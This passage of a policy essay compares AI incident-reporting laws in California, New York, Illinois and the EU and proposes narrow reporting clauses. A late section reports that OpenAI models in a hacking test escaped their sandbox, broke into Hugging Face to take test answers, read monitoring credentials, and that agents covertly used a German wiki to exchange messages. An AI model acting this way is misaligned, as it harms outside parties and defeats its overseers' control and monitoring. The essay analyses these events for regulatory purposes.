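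The rewrite replaced much of the act with California's text. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also narrowed the range of incidents developers must report. The New York State Senate's earlier text had included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt. An early version had also required outside evaluation, but CSIS says legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition.

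Some parts of New York's RAISE Act became broader when it was rewritten. The original defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the new version uses California's lower figure of more than 50. It also drops the original's requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)).

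The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by the large developers it oversees. These developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. The act gives the office no grounds for refusing a developer permission, although the requirement otherwise resembles a licence. The statement is similar to the UK's old data register, except that a private company must also name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Ownership has little obvious connection to catastrophic risk, although it could show officials whether a foreign government has a stake.

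New York's office can require additional reports if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. This is the broadest authority delegated by any of the three state laws. The office can expand what companies must report, but the statute sets the computing and revenue thresholds that determine which companies are covered.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

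The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe. This audit is similar to the auditor's opinion under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Illinois exempted smaller companies from the start by limiting the duty to developers with revenues above $500 million.

| | California (2025) | New York (amended 2026) | Illinois (2026) | Trend |
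|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Unchanged since 2023 |
| Revenue line for main duties | $500 million | Same | Same | Unchanged |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Unchanged |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Shorter |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee | Added |
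| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Added |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher |
| Can an agency add to reports? | No | Yes | Only to the registration form | Mixed |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | |

A developer that operates nationwide has to meet the strictest version of each duty. All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so from January 2027 a company with customers in New York will have to report within 72 hours, and California's 15-day deadline will hardly matter. The company's burden will have grown even though California has not changed its law. But because the states share wording, a company can write one framework for all three.

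Some legislators want to go beyond the template. A New York bill from May 2026 would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (Legilist's *S 10456* (2026)). Developers would then have to meet a safety standard as well as describe their practices. An Illinois bill would add a "child safety incident", meaning the death or injury of a minor, to the usual definitions, but the law Illinois enacted has no such category. If a state did add one, it would be the clearest sign yet of a mandate moving away from catastrophes, even if the new reports were worthwhile.

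### Europe's lower threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the act allowed the Commission to start fining model developers a year later.

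Serious incidents under the act include a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death can qualify, even if no model weights were stolen and no one lost control of the model. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. The code suggests deadlines for a first report that range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

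The Commission has two powers that American state officials lack. It can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which could mean raising or lowering it. The Commission can therefore raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper and still cover a smaller model that worries it.

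### Washington without a mandate

After abolishing its own reporting duty, the federal government tried to stop states from creating theirs. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override state laws. CSIS found that a possible federal bill drew on the main elements of the state laws.

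A federal law of that kind would extend reporting duties to states that have none, but it might end Illinois's audits. Illinois has also prepared for the possibility that Congress sets a federal standard without overriding state laws. Developers could then follow the federal rule instead of the Illinois one, but only if it also required independent audits. California and New York would accept a federal rule in place of their incident reporting requirements even if it did not require independent audits.

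The White House briefly considered stricter rules after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their models. Five leading developers had agreed to let a federal centre test models before release.

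On June 12, however, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew the models until July 1. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the overall result a licensing system in practice.

These events complicate the argument that avoiding a reporting mandate prevents government intervention. The federal government had no general requirement that developers report on frontier models, yet it kept two models off the market for more than two weeks. The June directive fits the warning from Ball's reader about harsher rules made in a panic, although the government might have issued it even if the 2023 order had survived.

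### More models over the same line

The 10^26 threshold has not changed since 2023, but it covers more models as companies train larger ones. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The same year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, with 90 per cent confidence, that there would be between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. They also found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the computing used for the largest model so far, would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 or so new models each year.

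These forecasts are hard to check against the current number of models because leading developers seldom publish how much computing they used. Outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. New York's office must publish a list of the large developers that register. From 2027, this list will give a firmer count of companies, but not of models.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold will drift even if the largest companies stop growing. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. If a company achieves 40 per cent of that and pays $2 per chip-hour, a model at the threshold costs

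$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \times \$2 \approx \$139 \text{ million}$$

If the price of computing then fell by a quarter each year, the same training run would cost about $33 million after five years and $8 million after ten. A university or a start-up could afford that. The revenue threshold would exempt a start-up from the heavier duties, but it is not indexed either.

The definition of a frontier model could also cover companies that train very little, because it counts the computing used for the original training run as well as for any later changes. On one reading, a company that downloads a model above the threshold and adapts it slightly has trained a frontier model. On a narrower reading, the company must have used that much computing itself. The narrower reading seems closer to what legislators intended, since they wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening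 smaller companies behind the frontier".

California's annual review is supposed to deal with this drift. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models at the frontier and to well-resourced developers. As the frontier advances, that should usually mean a higher threshold. But legislators were already considering wider coverage when they passed the narrow version. The law's opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

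### What supporters want next

Supporters of SB 53 describe it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, says the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The report recommends that California build up independent evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Ball sat on the report's advisory group, though he may not agree with all of it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

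California's government has already proposed much more. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, Governor Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and widen incident reporting (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Under the same recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

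A few months earlier, CSIS had concluded that mandatory shutdown provisions had lost support, since none of the newer state bills included one. The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to enact them. California has also passed two laws on auditing. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other requires anyone who audits AI systems to register from 2029. Moses points out that neither requires a developer to be audited. But the laws make such a requirement easier to add later, because the auditors and the rules for them would already exist.

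Sceptics can cite these changes as the growth they predicted. California passed a reporting law with no audits and no power to stop a model, and within fourteen months its governor was proposing to add both. The Trump administration regards the state laws as an obstacle to competing with China, and Levi and colleagues warn developers about an emerging patchwork of laws. But the pressure for expansion came from incidents close to the dangers that SB 53 names, such as cyberattacks and models evading control, rather than from the unrelated interests in Ball's scenario.

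### Is three years long enough?

The record is too short to show that AI reporting rules expand over time without shrinking back. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Important changes to older reporting rules often took longer than that. California's data breach law was in force for more than four years before legislators extended it to medical data, and the rules on dangerous pathogens expanded about five years after they began.

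Counting the new laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU suggests steady expansion, but it doesn't show whether mandates grow once they exist. The two clearest American tests are the changes to the 2023 order and the RAISE Act after they were signed. Trump revoked the order, and New York cut the act's penalties and narrowed its incident reports, while widening it in other ways. Neither case fits the claim that mandates only grow. Both changes came early, though, before companies had much experience complying or anyone had come to rely on the reports.

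The three states' laws are also weak evidence that each state decided separately to expand reporting, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. If California had set the threshold at 10^25, the other two would probably have done the same.

California will provide a better test in 2027. The Department of Technology may recommend a higher threshold in its review, while the governor's recommendations would add duties. If legislators adopt the new duties but ignore a recommendation to raise the threshold, that would be early evidence of the asymmetry critics describe.

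## How could model reporting be kept to catastrophic risk?

A reporting law can be narrow in subject, covering only certain kinds of danger, or narrow in severity, covering only very large harms. The American state laws on frontier models are narrow in both ways. A limit on subject would keep a safety agency out of the dispute over school lessons in Ball's scenario. A limit on severity reduces the number of reports but can leave officials unaware of near misses.

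### Purpose

Statements of purpose at the start of a statute rarely restrain anyone. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) opens with 16 findings on subjects from wildfire forecasting to whistleblowers, and none limits what the state may later ask developers to report.

A statement of purpose limits an agency more when it is part of the clause that grants the agency's powers. A court struck down the longer American merger form because the FTC had not shown that it was "necessary and appropriate" for enforcing antitrust law. A model-reporting law could similarly let officials ask only for information that helps them detect or prevent a catastrophe, and let developers challenge a question in court. But wealthy developers could also sue over useful questions, and the legislature could still require reports for other purposes, as Congress did with conflict minerals.

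### Coverage

All three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserve their main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Ball warned in 2024 about an agency that could lower a computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) later argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

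Their main criticism of computing thresholds is that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which gives better answers when it spends more computing on each question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

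The total is also hard to define. A developer might or might not count the computing that generates artificial training data, a run that crashes and restarts, or an experimental technique that adds nothing. Two states with the same threshold could count these differently, so that one covers a model and the other exempts it.

A law aimed at developers can also address dangers outside any single model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this an advantage, but it would also give officials more to ask each developer about. Under the older mandates, those who still had to report tended to have to provide more information over time.

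One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for small developers whose models turn out to be dangerous.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) caution against thresholds based on general features of a company. A leading AI developer may have few employees, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. This criticism applies much less to a threshold based on spending on AI research. Such a threshold would cover a laboratory that has billions in investment but nothing yet to sell, whereas SB 53's revenue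 test exempts that laboratory from the main duties.

Bommasani and colleagues would treat the amount of computing used to train a model only as a first filter. Its advantage is that developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas they can't fully test the model's capabilities until later.

### Harm

The definition of harm is the best place to limit which risks model reporting covers. SB 53's definition lists three causes: help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous attacks or crimes, and loss of control. A biased history lesson would fall outside that definition even if the computing threshold were lowered. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights, so it could cover many more disputes.

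But a closed list can leave out real catastrophes. Suppose criminals closely direct a model while it attacks a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The harm would meet SB 53's threshold, but the cause may not qualify because people supervised the attack.

### Incident trigger

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of reportable harms. They argue that this makes reports more consistent and complete, and that overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried the important reports. Officials would then review the reports regularly and revise the criteria, and legislators could consider authorizing agencies to expand them.

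Their example of such revision is California's data-breach law, which legislators amended several times as new threats appeared. Most of the amendments still served the law's original purpose, so the example supports growth in response to evidence better than drift, though a critic could cite the same amendments as a sign that mandates expand and don't shrink back.

The argument that important reports get buried is weaker for frontier AI than for data breaches. If ten developers each sent one doubtful report a month, an office would receive 120 a year. The UK's data regulator received about 14,000 breach reports in the first year of the GDPR. With so few companies reporting, officials could handle the reports from a broader trigger, provided that they have staff who understand them.

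### Content, recipient and use

SB 53 requires little information about an incident: the date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Europe's voluntary code calls for much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), a developer must describe the chain of events and the root cause, send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

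A law could require a short first notice and give officials the power to ask further questions about that incident only. Officials would get the details they need without adding permanent items to the form, but they would learn less about patterns across incidents.

SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records. This protects trade secrets and security, but few members of the public will defend a confidential register, which may be one reason the Treasury could abandon most company-ownership reporting so quickly. Another drawback, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, is that developers bear most of the burden of reporting and the public gets little of the benefit if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority.

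California's officials may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and SB 53 does not limit what the recipients may do with them. A clause allowing the reports to be used only for work on catastrophic risk would be the most direct answer to Ball's scenario, because officials could not then search them for evidence in a dispute about schools. Congress put a similar protection in CIRCIA, and American aviation has a confidential reporting system run by NASA rather than the regulator. The drawback of such a clause is that an official who learned of an unrelated crime from a report would have to prove it with other evidence.

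### Who may change the threshold?

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that an agency should define "frontier model" and keep the definition up to date, because numbers in a statute become obsolete too quickly. They oppose heavy regulation now but think governments should prepare to regulate later.

SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the underlying model. Changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new bill, while an agency could have changed it much faster.

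The model would also have fallen below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. A run of that size costs roughly $139 million at common chip prices, so $6 million buys only about 4 per cent as many operations.

Winter and Bullock want to give an agency the power that critics of the ratchet fear. They accept that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and suggest limiting the agency's authority and keeping the agency responsive to Congress and the White House. But in Ball's scenario, legislators contribute to the problem, so a written limit on the agency's authority is a better safeguard than political oversight.

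Several arrangements fall between full delegation and a fixed number.

| Who may change what | If computing gets cheaper | If a cheaply trained model proves dangerous | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency may move the threshold either way | Agency can raise it | Agency can lower it | Agency can widen its own remit |
| Agency may only raise the threshold | Agency can raise it | Needs a new law | Agency can exempt nearly everyone |
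| Agency sets the threshold, but the statute fixes the harms | Agency can raise it | Agency can lower it | Small developers may have to report |
| Legislature votes on every change | Needs a vote | Needs a vote | The number may never change |

An agency that can only raise the threshold could exempt developers that legislators never meant to cover but that cross it as computing gets cheaper. It could not fix the DeepSeek problem, in which a capable model falls below the threshold. An agency that wants less regulation could also raise the threshold until almost nobody reports, so the law would need to guarantee some minimum coverage.

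A more promising approach is for the statute to fix which harms developers must report on. If an agency then lowered the threshold for reporting, more developers would have to report, but still only about weapons, autonomous attacks and loss of control. New York did almost the reverse by fixing the thresholds and letting an office expand what developers must report.

Requiring legislators to vote on every change gives the most democratic control, but they may never hold the vote. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports shows that a number can go uncorrected for a long time, even when an agency has the power to change it. As a compromise, an update could take effect after a waiting period unless legislators block it. Successive presidents raised the computer-speed threshold for exports at least seven times under a similar arrangement.

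None of these arrangements works well if the mandate uses the wrong unit. Winter and Bullock note that the European Commission has wide discretion to decide which models pose systemic risk, but the EU's AI Act requires it to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. Developers often can't tell whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own duties. Changing the unit should probably require a vote, because it can alter coverage in ways that are hard to see, as the US government's new measure of computer speed did in 2006.

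### Expiry

An expiry date on the whole law would be risky because legislators may lose interest in a rare danger, as the lapse of the American chemical-security rules showed. A safer approach is to make the core of the law permanent and put expiry dates only on the requirements an agency adds.

Even temporary additions can last. In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a class of drugs related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025.

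### Would these laws have caught the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, moved through the company's research network and reached the internet. They then identified Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, as a possible source of the test answers, broke into it and took the answers.

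The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody appears to have been hurt.

The incident involved two of the causes in California's law: a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading control. But three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and this one injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

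The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its conditions separately.

| Condition in SB 53 | Did the incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Unclear. The models broke through restrictions, but the public did not know whether they tried to hide this |
| It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour | Arguably. The test was meant to produce hacking, but not an escape or an attack on a real company |
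| It thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | The hardest to meet, because the damage was so far from a catastrophe |

They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. Later evidence slightly strengthens the case on the first condition. Axios reported in August that the models had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security-monitoring tool, but reading credentials does not prove that the models deceived anyone.

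The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the test was designed to produce the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it gives the simpler explanation that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but this incident was an autonomous attack by a frontier model on another company, which is very close to the danger the law describes. As Arnold and Llerena argue, officials often need a report to judge whether an incident shows deception or greater risk, so a law shouldn't require proof of either before a report is due.

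The case for a report is stronger in Europe because the AI Act covers serious harm to property, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised servers and replace its credentials. The voluntary code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable, though future incidents may not be.

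The act may not cover the incident, because its duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI said that the more capable of the two models it named was an internal prototype it never meant to release. If the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the European market, its part in the attack would help to bring the incident under the act. It is also unclear how much harm counts as serious.

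OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules. But the office found the documents insufficient and asked for more, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The power to ask for more information matters as much as the wording of the trigger, and SB 53 doesn't give California's office a comparable power.

Even a broader trigger can't make a developer report something it has missed. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and exchanged messages in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reported that outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, discovered the activity.

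California's narrow wording did not prevent pressure for broader rules. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the incident. By August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attack would have alarmed legislators anyway, but learning that nobody had to report it gave them another reason to act.

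### A short law under three pressures

The following clauses are narrow in subject but cover some near misses.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The office may ask only for information that helps it detect, prevent or respond to a catastrophe. |
| Coverage | A developer must report if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year. |
| Harm | A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident with one of SB 53's three causes. |
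| Trigger | A developer must report any catastrophe involving its models. It must also report if someone steals a model's weights, or if a model escapes a test environment or breaks into an outside system without instructions to do so. |
| Content | The developer gives the date, the models involved and a short account within 72 hours. The office may ask more about that incident for six months. |
| Recipient | The office keeps reports confidential and publishes yearly totals. |
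| Use | Officials may use reports only to deal with catastrophic risk or enforce this law. |
| Amendment | The office may raise the spending threshold if at least five developers remain covered. It may add a cause of catastrophe, and near misses from that cause, for one year. Other changes need a vote. |
| Expiry | An added cause lapses after a year unless legislators adopt it, and the office can't renew it. The rest of the law is permanent. |

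This law would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Coverage depends on the developer, so the law would have applied even though one model was an internal prototype. No one would have had to decide whether the models had been deceptive.

Under a fixed computing threshold, many more developers would have to report as training got cheaper. The clauses above would not cover them for that reason alone.

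Rising research budgets could still push more developers over the threshold. A developer that spends $500 million on research now and increases its budget by 20 per cent a year would cross it in about four years. The office could prevent this by raising the threshold. But it could not lower the threshold to cover a small company with a dangerous model, so the DeepSeek problem would remain until legislators acted.

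Suppose a chatbot encourages several teenagers to harm themselves, some die, and the deaths become a scandal. The deaths would not be reportable, because they have none of the three causes. The office could not temporarily add a cause to cover them either, because they came from separate conversations rather than one incident that could kill more than 50 people. The use clause would also stop officials from searching old reports for evidence about the chatbot.

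The legislature could still amend the law, and parents would have good reason to demand action. A separate law on child safety would serve them better than a new category in this one, because it could cover smaller companies and require information that matters to families. But legislators might find it quicker to add a line to an existing law, as Congress did when it added conflict minerals to securities disclosure.

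Suppose that criminals direct a model, step by step, to shut down the computers of several hospitals, and staff restore them before any patient dies. The attack would not be reportable, because the model followed instructions. If the office found that such an attack could kill more than 50 people, it could add human-directed cyberattacks to the reporting requirement for a year. Developers would then have to report any further attempts they discovered, but not the first attack. If legislators failed to vote within the year, the duty would end even if the attacks continued.
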